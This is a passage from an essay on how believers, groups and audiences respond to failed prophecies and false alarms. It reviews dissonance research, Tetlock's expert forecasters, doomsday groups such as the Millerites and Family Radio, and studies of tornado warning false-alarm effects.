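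The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a different objection in an interview with The Debrief, saying that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to flying saucers deepened after the failure. Martin renamed herself Sister Thedra and spent decades channelling messages from Jesus and extraterrestrials. The Laugheads went to Latin America with her to study psychic messages, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer on the word of a different psychic. Kelly had already argued that this is the wrong test. The psychologists said only that the Millerites should have given up Miller's prediction when Christ failed to return in 1844, not that they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, only belief in Martin's flood and its cancellation is relevant.

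Kelly is right about what the book claimed, but Gulyas's point matters more for understanding what people do after a miss. The absence of a flood was overwhelming evidence against the prediction but weaker evidence against the existence of aliens, so someone could reasonably stop believing in the flood and keep much of their belief in aliens. The failure should have most damaged trust in messages received through automatic writing, since the date had come from them. Martin and the Laugheads seem to have learned very little about this, because they gave up the date but kept the method that had produced it.

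Even the retractions partly preserved the prophecy, since saying that spirits were lifted instead of bodies reinterprets it so that it came true, as dissonance theory would predict. Kelly accepts that members held on to the Christmas message for some days. So the case still shows people explaining away a failure, though briefly and with a researcher's encouragement. It does not give good support to the claim that made the book famous, that failure turned a secretive group into an evangelising one. Kelly addresses the wider question of survival in a separate review of how other religious groups fared.

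### A large test of dissonance theory

The theory of cognitive dissonance could be sound even if the story that introduced it is false, because it also rests on decades of laboratory experiments. In the most common kind, called induced compliance, an experimenter gets people to write an essay supporting something they oppose and then measures whether they oppose it less. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more discomfort than people who were following instructions, and should relieve it by moving their opinion towards the essay.

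The older experiments often reported huge effects from tiny samples. In a 1983 experiment with ten students in each condition, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked the students to write about banning alcohol on campus. They found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, while a typical effect in social psychology is less than half a standard deviation.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 students for an improved version of that experiment, run in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). In nearly all the laboratories, the unpopular policy was a substantial rise in tuition fees, and the students thought a university committee would read what they wrote.

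Experimenters told some students to write arguments for the policy. They asked others to do the same, but reminded them that the choice was completely theirs and waited for them to agree. A comparison group, also reminded that the choice was theirs, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Most laboratories had asked for the students' opinions at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change directly. They excluded students who guessed the purpose of the study or did not expect to be at the same university the next year. They also excluded one laboratory where too many students dropped out, which left 3,822 people for the main comparison.

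| What the students wrote | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Rise in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| For the policy, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Other topics, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. The gap between the two groups who wrote in favor of the policy was 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction. The 95% confidence interval reached only 0.04 in the predicted direction, so any effect of freedom of choice here is very small.

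Writing for the policy raised students' support for it by about half a point more than writing about other topics did. This fits Festinger's original theory, in which inconsistency alone is enough to cause dissonance, and the students who wrote for the policy did report more discomfort and conflict. But they may instead have persuaded themselves while thinking up good arguments. If discomfort had driven the change, one would expect the most uncomfortable students to have changed their opinions most. Among those who wrote for the policy after being reminded of their freedom, the students who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up supporting it less. This is some evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because strong opponents of higher fees would be both harder to persuade and more upset by the task.

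Two defenders of the theory, the psychologists Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, replied that students in the instructed group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance as well. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) identified nine earlier experiments whose instructed groups had felt even freer, but whose results had still counted as support for the theory. Another team of critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more after writing for the policy. Sleegers and colleagues answered that students with strong views might feel less free and also be less willing to change their opinions.

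The earlier evidence is also poor by current standards. Sleegers and colleagues listed about a hundred previous experiments of this type. All but a handful had fewer than 35 people per condition, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Small samples give erratic results, and if journals mostly print the successes, the published effects will be far too large.

The experiment did not test what happens after a failed prophecy. Its students had predicted nothing, and they spent at most five minutes writing an essay about a policy they disliked. None of them had lost a job for a belief or waited up all night with fellow believers. Sleegers and colleagues say that they did not disprove cognitive dissonance, and that other kinds of experiment may still support it. But someone who thinks that committed believers become more convinced after a failed prophecy can no longer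 cite the Chicago case, or the theory's most popular experiment, as evidence that a well-understood mechanism causes this.

Sleegers and colleagues also worried that defenders of the theory can explain away almost any failed test. If people do not change their opinion, defenders can say those people blamed their discomfort on something else or decided the matter was trivial. Critics of the replication suggested that the essays were too long and that the pandemic had interfered. Sleegers and colleagues asked whether anyone would have raised these objections if the experiment had succeeded.

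### Experts who lost their bets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades studying how political experts deal with predictions that fail. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They forecast, for example, whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power and whether Quebec would leave Canada.

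Tetlock tested how well the experts learned by having some of them make what he called "reputational bets". Before the outcome was known, each expert stated how confident they were in their own view of the situation and in the main rival view, and how likely the outcome was if each view was correct. Afterwards, Tetlock could use Bayes' rule to calculate from these figures how much the expert's confidence should have changed, and compare that with how much it did. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site that summarises the book, describes this as a test of whether experts change their beliefs as much as they should.

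An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory that gives a regime an 80% chance of surviving the next five years. A rival theory gives it 30%. The regime then falls, an outcome with a 20% chance under the expert's theory and 70% under the rival's. The odds on the expert's theory should go from 7:3 to 2:3, so confidence should drop from 70% to 40%. An expert who drops only to 65% has made a sixth of the required change.

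Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed generally changed their minds much less than they should have, given the probabilities they had stated earlier. The experts he called hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, fell furthest short. Those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and hedge their predictions, came closer to the change implied by Bayes' rule, but they also changed their minds too little.

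The experts gave reasons for not changing their minds, which Tetlock catalogued as belief-system defences. In the example, an expert using such a defence waits until the outcome is known, then raises the probability that the theory gave it. Suppose the expert now says that, properly understood, the theory always gave the regime a 50% chance of falling. Confidence in the theory then needs to drop only from 70% to about 63%. The arithmetic is correct, but the expert has changed one of the inputs.

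These experts revised their beliefs too little even though they were not facing public ridicule and had not given up their homes, so people can revise too little without being desperate. Each of the experts' defences is sometimes true, and whether a listener should accept one depends largely on what the forecaster said before the outcome.

### When each defence is fair

**"It almost happened."** Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power were especially likely to think the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. A near miss can be evidence for a forecaster's view. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% voted for sovereignty, and an expert who had given separation an even chance understood the province better than one who had called it impossible. The defence is fair if people who reject the forecaster's theory can see that the outcome was close.

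To claim fairly that a forecast was almost right, a forecaster needs to have said in advance what would count as a near miss, such as a vote within two points. The forecaster also has to accept the same reasoning after a narrow success. If separation had won by one point, those who had predicted it with certainty would have been almost wrong. Tetlock found that experts seldom saw it that way, and he subtitled a 1998 paper on the subject "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Even a fair claim does little for anyone who had said 95%, because a vote that close suggests that the chance was somewhere near half.

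Paul Ehrlich has defended his famine forecasts partly by arguing that only the timing was wrong. This defence is fair if a forecaster had published probabilities that gave later years a substantial share. But if the forecaster gave the event a 90% chance of happening by the date, the defence assumes that something they thought unlikely happened. That is possible, but listeners should first lower their confidence in the theory.

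The forecaster also needs to have stated how late the event could be before the forecast failed. No evidence can count against a prediction that something will happen "by 1995, or else later." A final date, or at least a list of developments that should be visible by the original date, lets others tell a forecast that was too early from one that was false.

**"The conditions were not met."** An economist who predicts that rapid market reform will bring growth may say, after a slump, that the government never really carried out the reform. That is a good answer if the economist had defined "rapid reform" beforehand in terms an opponent could check, and the government did not do it. The prediction is then void, like a bet on a cancelled match, and the economist gets no credit for it. The answer is worthless if the economist defines the reform only after seeing the slump.

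C. P. Snow could not use this defence, because his ten-year warning was conditional on the arms race continuing, and it did continue. A forecaster who names no condition cannot use it either. An unconditional forecast of 80% already includes the chance that governments will change course, so when they do, the forecaster has misjudged something the figure was supposed to cover.

Warnings that people act on are the hardest case, because the warner hopes the condition for the catastrophe will not be met. The warner should have said beforehand which actions would be enough to prevent the catastrophe and how likely it would remain if people took only some of them.

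**"It was the right mistake."** Some experts who had overestimated the Soviet Union's strength said that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous. This can be a sound defence of a decision, since cheap protection is worth buying even against an unlikely danger, but it doesn't justify a wrong probability. The forecaster needs to have stated the probability separately from the consequences of each mistake, so that listeners could see that the advice to act did not depend on the event being likely. A forecaster who said "10%, and that is enough to justify acting" has nothing to retract when the date passes. One who said 90%, because 10% would not have got anyone's attention, may have given good advice about what to do but still owes listeners a correction.

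## Which groups survive a missed date

Whether a group survives a failed prophecy is a separate question from what its members believe afterward. Researchers disagree about how often groups survive, partly because they count the same groups differently.

### Two readings of the same record

For decades most scholars of new religions thought that groups usually survive a failed prediction. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, wrote that "Times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups." He reasoned that outsiders notice only the date, while members also share a wide set of beliefs, regular worship and friendships, which help sustain them when the prediction fails. Members reinterpret the predicted event as having happened invisibly, which Melton calls spiritualization. They also pray together and encourage one another until the group recovers, which he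 calls reaffirmation.

In a 1999 review of the research, the sociologist Lorne Dawson also concluded that most groups survive, and pointed to decisive leadership and support among members as reasons some cope better than others. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, repeated this view in 2011, writing that disappointed believers "redouble their faith".

Kelly argues that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Part of the argument is that survivorship bias can make groups look more durable than they are. For example, if 100 groups miss a date and 30 survive, but researchers hear about 24 of the survivors and only 7 of the 70 that collapse, the published cases will show a survival rate of 77% instead of 30%. Kelly also claims that demise is the most common outcome even in the published case studies. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend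 on guesses about unrecorded groups.

The same bias can affect the account of a single group. One of Melton's four main examples is the Universal Link, a network of spirit mediums that began in England in 1961. A Christlike visitor had told one of them that he would reveal himself by Christmas morning 1967 "through the medium of nuclear evolution". Nothing visible happened. Nellie Cain, a member in Michigan, wrote that people should have looked for the inner meaning of the words, and a year later she reported a great outpouring of cosmic energy. Her writings show how a loyal member explained the failure, but people who had given up by January 1968 were unlikely to write such accounts. Melton gives no membership figures, so the network might have kept nearly all its members or only a few.

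### The Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses

William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers later settled on 22 October 1844. Dunfield (2011), in *Challenging Authority*, cites estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 Millerites by that year. The psychologists who studied Dorothy Martin's group wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton disagreed, pointing to the "several million present-day Millerites".

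Most of those millions are Seventh-day Adventists, whose church grew out of an idea that Hiram Edson, a farmer, had on the morning after the failure. Edson's group in Port Gibson, New York, had waited in his barn until midnight. At dawn some went home, and he led the rest in prayer before they set out to comfort other believers. On the way he concluded that Christ had been due to enter the innermost room of the temple in heaven that day, not to leave the temple. On this view, Miller's date was right, but the event had taken place where nobody on earth could see it.

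Melton says that most Millerites gradually accepted this, but that seems unlikely given the Adventists' later membership. They had about 3,500 members when they formed a national church in 1863, which is 7% of the lower estimate of Millerites in 1844, and many of them must have been later converts or children. The Evangelical Adventists, a rival body that stayed closer to Miller's teaching, had died out by the 1920s.

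*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) reports that the small Adventist branch eventually grew to 16.3 million members. It has refused to set dates but still teaches that Christ will return soon. Adventists celebrated 150 years of preaching this in October 1994, although *The Fragmenting of Apocalypticism within a Denominationalizing Sect* (Lawson, 2019) describes considerable tension over the belief among North American members. So the psychologists were roughly right about Miller's movement, and Melton was right that a successful church came out of it. But counting members today can make the whole movement look durable because one branch was very successful.

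The Jehovah's Witnesses also have roots among the Millerites, and their early leaders accepted dates in 1874, 1878 and 1881. In the late 1960s the Watch Tower Society, which runs the movement, began teaching that 6,000 years of human history would end in the autumn of 1975. The Society strongly hinted in its publications that Armageddon would follow, but did not quite promise it.

The Society's yearly count of active preachers fell 3%, from a peak of about 2.25 million in 1976 to 2.18 million two years later. More than 3% must have left or stopped preaching, since converts were replacing some of them. By 1980 the count had passed its 1976 peak. Richard Singelenberg found that Witnesses in the Netherlands preached more as 1975 approached and less afterwards, the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts.

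The Jehovah's Witnesses are the clearest case of a large movement that kept most of its members after a missed date. The Watch Tower Society had not staked everything on the predicted year and had long practice in revising its chronology. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, identifies four periods in the Society's calculations and argues that it does not think of prophecy as prediction that can fail. Members also had meetings and door-to-door preaching that did not depend on the date.

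### Two groups that went underground

Two American groups that expected nuclear war made similar preparations but had very different experiences afterwards. In 1962, the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described one of these groups, a Pentecostal church led by a prophet they called Mrs Shepard. On 4 July, 135 members entered fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed for the full 42 days until she told them to come out. A few hours later she asked the congregation whether they had had victory, and they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread her prophecies, decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. They remained firm in their belief but did not try to recruit anyone.

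The other group was a small breakaway Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, led by a chiropractor, Leland Jensen. He believed he was the return of Jesus, and said nuclear war would start at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. He had also written that any religion unable to name the day and hour "lacks Divine Guidance". With Jensen's permission, Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins waited in the shelters with his followers, and they report what happened in *When the Bombs Drop* (1983).

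About 150 people in four states had planned to take shelter. In the shared shelter in Missoula, the predicted time of 5:55 passed almost without comment, and by midnight two-thirds of the people had slipped away. Jensen moved the date of the war to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, but few people prepared for the second date and the researchers met nobody who believed in the third. About 80 people came to a communal meal on the eve of the predicted war, 36 to the next one on 16 May, and 11 to the one on 27 September. Jensen brought a box of his books to the May meal and urged everyone to go out and teach, but nobody took a copy.

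The collapse was smaller than attendance suggests, because some of the 80 attendees were friends and relatives who had never believed. Six months later, Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who had rejected Jensen. But all the believers in Arkansas left the group, and only about five remained in Colorado and Wyoming.

Balch and colleagues attributed the difference between Jensen's followers and Mrs Shepard's church to circumstances on the day. Each of her shelters had an intercom and a strong leader, so doubters got an answer quickly, and the members faced the press together when they came out. Jensen's followers were scattered, he had made no plan for reaching them, and they did not meet as a group for 17 days. Balch and colleagues thought Martin's group had the same advantage as Mrs Shepard's, but that part of the comparison is much weaker now that Kelly has shown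 how far a researcher helped Martin's group recover. The explanation is still plausible, but it rests mainly on two groups that also differed in other ways.

Jensen's sect survived repeated failed predictions, but ordinary members reacted less to each one. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, count twenty predicted dates between 1980 and 1995, eighteen of them set by Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase. Jensen and Chase followed each failure with press releases and calls for more recruiting. In 1986, when Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would hit the earth, ordinary members made hardly any preparations and began offering excuses before the date. By the 1990s most ignored the predictions, and one said, "I think we're immune to it now."

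They turned their attention to running the group. Jensen set up a twelve-person council to prepare for world government, which passed "laws" for a sect of fewer than a hundred people and met under formal rules of debate. Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which an organisation swaps its original aim for one it can achieve. Members left faster in the 1990s, though mostly over doctrine and the council's meddling in their private lives. A 1994 membership list had 66 names in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere.

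### Family Radio

The best financial records come from Family Radio, a Christian broadcaster in California with 164 stations and relays in the United States. Its president, Harold Camping, said that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world on 21 October. The network spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the warning, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

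Outsiders often suspect that people who profess such beliefs are only going along with their friends. Augenblick and three other economists tested this with Camping's followers on the two Sundays before the date, at a table outside a Bible study he led. They offered each volunteer either $5 that day or a larger sum in four weeks. The later payment would be worthless if Camping was right, since believers expected to be in heaven or living through hell on earth by then.

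Each volunteer saw a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 immediately. The researchers then flipped one or more coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball, and a volunteer who had circled its sum received a cheque they could not cash for four weeks. Anyone else received $5 straight away. Volunteers had no reason to misstate their preferences, because circling a sum only meant accepting it if its ball was drawn. Someone who gave the prophecy an 80% chance and didn't otherwise mind waiting would want at least $25, since a one-in-five chance of $25 is worth $5.

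The researchers made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expect the end but did not accept Camping's date. The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 turned down every sum below $500, and the other held out for $200. If Camping's followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, they must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. A volunteer whose choice depended on a single coin, and who secretly doubted the prophecy but refused every sum to keep up the pretence, would have given up about $37 on average.

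Augenblick and colleagues also varied the chance that the choice would count, from 6% to 50%, to see whether belief weakened when it cost more. They found no weakening, but with 23 people they could have detected only a large effect. The volunteers had gone to hear Camping in person, and about half of those approached at the two sites declined after reading the consent form. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Camping's closest followers were sincere, but much weaker evidence about the listeners who sent him money.

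People who had been sincerely certain of the date still tried to save the prediction after it failed. The researchers read 1,538 posts from an online forum for believers. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun in New Zealand, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay proposing midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed there, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the world would still end in October.

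Reports blamed the failed prediction for a collapse in Family Radio's wealth. Religion News Service's *Harold Camping may be facing doomsday but not the one he intended* (2013) gave net assets of $135 million in 2007 and $29.2 million at the end of 2011. But according to International Business Times' *Harold Camping's Family Radio Worth $72M*, net assets were already down to $72 million in the filing for 2009. About three-fifths of the fall therefore came well before the predicted date. Disappointed donors cannot have caused that part of the fall, though spending on the warning may have contributed to it.

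Donations are a better measure of how supporters reacted. Family Radio's *Family Stations 2014 IRS 990 Return* (2017) lists donations of $18.7 million in 2010, $17.0 million in 2011, $6.2 million in 2012, $5.3 million in 2013 and $5.4 million in 2014. Giving fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2012 and had not recovered by 2014. Camping's stroke in June 2011, which took the network's best-known voice off the air, may explain some of the drop. Still, we would expect a fall this large if many donors had given because they believed the date.

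The organisation survived by selling assets. It took out a $30 million loan in 2012, according to Christianity Today's *Is Harold Camping's Radio Empire Nearing Its Own Apocalypse* (2013), and sold its three largest stations. Broadcasting licences are valuable to buyers who do not believe the prophecy, so the network could keep going for years even if it lost most of its donors. In 2014 it still had 128 employees and net assets of $45.4 million, although it spent twice what it received in donations. Its tax return described a mission of preaching the gospel and comforting listeners with scripture and music, and did not mention the end of the world.

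### What counts as survival

The answer to whether these groups survived depends on the measure:

| Group and date | Did an organisation last? | Did most supporters stay? | Known history after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1844 | Only through successor churches | Few joined the branch that grew | Over 180 years |
| Universal Link, 1967 | Yes | Unknown | About a year |
| Mrs Shepard's church, around 1960 | Yes | Yes | Weeks |
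| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Over 50 years |
| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Yes | In Missoula, mostly; elsewhere, no | 16 years |
| Family Radio, 2011 | Yes | Donations fell by two-thirds | At least 3 years |

Every group in the table survived in the sense that some organisation carried on, as Melton would expect. Only the Witnesses clearly survived in the stricter sense of keeping most of their support for several years. Kelly also discusses the Millerites and Jensen's sect, and a reader could reasonably count either as a survival or a demise.

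These cases don't show how often groups survive a missed date, because researchers and reporters chose them for being large, lasting or unusually accessible. The true survival rate is therefore probably lower than they suggest.

### Proposed reasons for survival

Groups often say that the predicted event did happen, but invisibly. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child. No baby came, and she died within weeks. A follower said that God had taken the child to heaven straight from the womb, and Melton says that most of her followers stayed. The Adventists' explanation that the event took place in a heavenly temple worked equally well. But Jensen also said that a "spiritual stone" had hit the earth in place of Halley's comet, and Camping lost donations despite saying that a spiritual judgement had occurred. Groups that kept their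 supporters and groups that lost them both used this explanation, so it cannot be enough by itself. Its main advantage is that no later event can refute it.

Setting a new date has a much worse record. Fewer Millerites accepted each new date, and Jensen's second and third dates in 1980 attracted almost nobody. The follower who rescued Southcott's prophecy then predicted the child would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when it didn't. A rival who replaced him said the child would come after a testing period of unknown length, and groups descended from his followers were still waiting in the 1980s. The groups that lasted longest mostly stopped naming dates, or committed to less when they named one.

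A leader who blames human error may admit that the prediction was wrong, as Miller did and as Camping did in March 2012. Few Millerites followed Miller in this, and Camping's admission came too late to show whether an earlier one would have kept his donors. More often, a group blames its reading of a message and keeps its trust in the source, as Mrs Shepard's church did when it decided that it had misread her. Chase made this a general rule by saying that prophecies come from God while he only made predictions, which could be wrong, though he later boasted of "a 100 percent track record."

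Camping himself had also hedged a prediction, in a 1992 book that named September 1994 as a possible date for the Rapture. Family Radio survived that failure, and by 2007 it was the 17th-largest owner of radio stations in the country. The two predictions differed in how much publicity they got as well as in how confident he was, but their outcomes fit the idea that a missed date harms a group less if the prediction was hedged.

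There is better evidence that groups survive when they have purposes besides the date. The Witnesses had their preaching, the Adventists built a church around much more than 1844, and Family Radio had been broadcasting long before Camping's prophecies. During the summer of 1980, Jensen's followers talked less about war and more about living by Baha'i principles. The difference between Missoula and the other states suggests that social ties mattered as well as doctrine. Believers everywhere had the same teachings and the same failed date, but those in Missoula also had neighbours, family and close friends in the sect. However, some of the distant groups were only about two years old, so their members may just have been less committed.

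Kelly adds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when they rely on a leader's revelations or claims to divinity. This makes sense because believers can blame a failed biblical date on the person who calculated it and keep the Bible, whereas a failed revelation discredits the prophet. Miller's heirs fit this pattern, as does the break-up of Martin's circle. Southcott's followers do not, because her prophecy came from her own visions, and neither does Mrs Shepard's church, which held together for at least some weeks. Jensen is hard to classify because he drew on the Bible while claiming to be a figure foretold in it. The effect is also hard to separate from size and wealth, since the Bible-based groups here were mostly the larger ones.

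### How far secular movements are similar

A secular risk movement has some of the same strengths and weaknesses. If it has staff, property and other work, it can survive a missed date, and its income may fall long before it closes. Its leaders may keep making forecasts after its supporters have stopped listening. If it names many dates, its members may learn to discount them in advance, as Jensen's followers did, and spend their time on committees instead.

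A secular movement can't use the most durable religious explanation, which is that the predicted event happened on a spiritual plane. The nearest equivalents are that someone averted the famine or nuclear war, or that it will come later, and other people can look for evidence of either claim.

Religious and secular movements also reward belief differently. Augenblick and colleagues model a faith in which only complete belief earns salvation, so people have a reason to be either fully convinced or not convinced at all. The Family Radio followers' answers fit this model, with hardly any in the middle. In a secular movement, someone who puts the danger at 10% can have good reason to take part. After a missed date, that person can lower the estimate to 8% and stay without denying the failure.

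Most supporters of a secular cause have also given up less than Jensen's followers, some of whom had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near him or gone into debt to build shelters. A person who has signed petitions and made donations can leave more easily, so a secular movement may lose casual supporters faster after a missed date. Its full-time staff are more like Jensen's core members, because they may have built careers and friendships around the danger.

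Secular movements also depend more on outside experts. Camping's followers believed in his date although most Christian authorities disputed it, but a warning about famine or software needs the support of scientists or engineers, who can withdraw it when the evidence changes. This makes a secular movement easier to correct and, if it has overstated its case, easier to destroy. Although a church may reasonably count its own survival as a success, the end of a risk movement can be a good outcome, because a movement that continues after its danger has turned out to be imaginary wastes its supporters' money.

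## Whether audiences stop listening after false alarms

A secular risk movement needs the continued attention of outsiders such as voters, officials and scientists, and it may lose them after a missed date even if its own members stay. The best measurements of how outsiders react to false alarms come from the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false. If people stop listening to a source that is usually wrong, the effect should be visible in how they respond to these warnings.

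### The false alarm ratio

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. If a forecast office issues 20 tornado warnings in a year, and for 15 of them no tornado touches down in the warned area at the warned time, the ratio is 15/20, or 75%.

Missed events do not affect this ratio. If two more tornadoes strike that year without a warning, it is still 75%, but the probability of detection, which is the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of, falls to 5/7, or 71%. An office can therefore lower its false alarm ratio by issuing no warning in doubtful cases, but it will usually miss more tornadoes.

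The Weather Service has come under pressure to reduce false alarms. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, it concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a review by an American research institute, found that the service had since met its goal for reducing false alarms in nine years out of 12, but had consistently fallen short on detecting tornadoes and giving people enough notice. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms do.

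### Deaths, trust and behaviour

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms, because the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

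These effects are large, but the evidence for them is indirect. Nobody observed whether the people who died had ignored a warning. Simmons and Sutter allowed for differences such as tornado strength and warning time, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways they did not measure.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a survey to examine how false alarms might lead to deaths. People who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also matched the answers to official records and found that people's opinions of the warnings partly reflected the errors they had lived through.

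The link between trust and action is the least certain, because a survey cannot show that one causes the other. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that people who trusted science more were much more willing to take precautions, but that raising or lowering their trust in an experiment had no detectable effect on that willingness.

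Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, compared what people said they did during a tornado or tornado warning with their county's false alarm ratio over three years. They completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, calling within weeks of each event. A false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

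Yet the people they interviewed had little idea how often warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, nearly two-thirds answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual share of false warnings did not predict people's estimates, and those estimates did not predict whether people acted.

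People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them. The counties may also have differed in some other way. Some had just experienced violent tornadoes while others had experienced only a warning, which could easily change how many people took shelter. Everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide far fewer than 804 independent tests. Only 11% of sampled households gave an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

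Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such harm in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, about 87% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false alarms, but respondents put the figure at 39%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. Respondents in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were no less likely to say they had acted on a warning. Given the surveys' margins of error, the odds of acting could fall by at most about 6% for each ten-point rise in the ratio, well below the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

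Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. People who thought warnings were accurate were more likely to have acted too. These two opinions ought to be near opposites, yet they were almost unrelated in the surveys. Some respondents may have given high answers to everything, so this is weak evidence that false alarms encourage people to act.

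| Study | What the researchers measured | Higher actual ratio | Belief that false alarms are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More casualties | Not measured |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Trust and intended response | Partly shaped opinions of accuracy | Less trust, weaker intention to act |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported behaviour in the past few weeks | Less protective action | No clear effect |
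| Lim and colleagues | Reported behaviour after past warnings | No clear effect | Slightly more action |

### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because researchers studied different people at different times. Trainor and colleagues phoned people within weeks, while memories were fresh, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on people's recollection of earlier tornadoes. Surveys also leave out people killed by tornadoes, so if false alarms mainly affect a small number of people who then die, casualty records could show an effect that surveys miss.

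The southeastern counties also had very high false alarm ratios. About 30% of the people in the surveys by Lim and colleagues lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been a false alarm. If people lose most of their trust as the ratio rises from, say, 30% to 60%, comparing counties at 80% and 100% will show little of that loss.

Most people also don't use the official definition of a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. A resident who watches a funnel cloud pass overhead without touching down may think the forecaster did well, although the warning is officially recorded as a false alarm.

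Relief may also soften the effect. Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt when a warning turned out to be false. Relief and gratitude increased most compared with how people felt under a warning, while anger did not change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions next time, though 44% said it would make them more critical. These answers do not suggest that people felt cheated, although people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour.

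The reaction can be much worse when there was no good reason for the alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people downstream of a large dam in Washington state. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the siren that warns of the dam's collapse, and residents spent more than 40 minutes trying to evacuate. Seven more false alarms followed in under four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably a mistake.

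Carnation is a single case, and reactions there varied. The director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left it better prepared. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, told Nautilus that false alarms have made some communities less vigilant and others hypervigilant.

The content of warnings may matter more than their number. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather communication at the University of Illinois, says that the cry-wolf effect is smaller than one would expect. His team found that people tire of repetitive or ineffective warnings but will tolerate many if the warnings tell them what to do. When he spoke, Illinois had already had 210 tornadoes that year, against a previous record of 142. The state's climatologist admitted in the same report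 that he sometimes dismisses flood and thunderstorm warnings.

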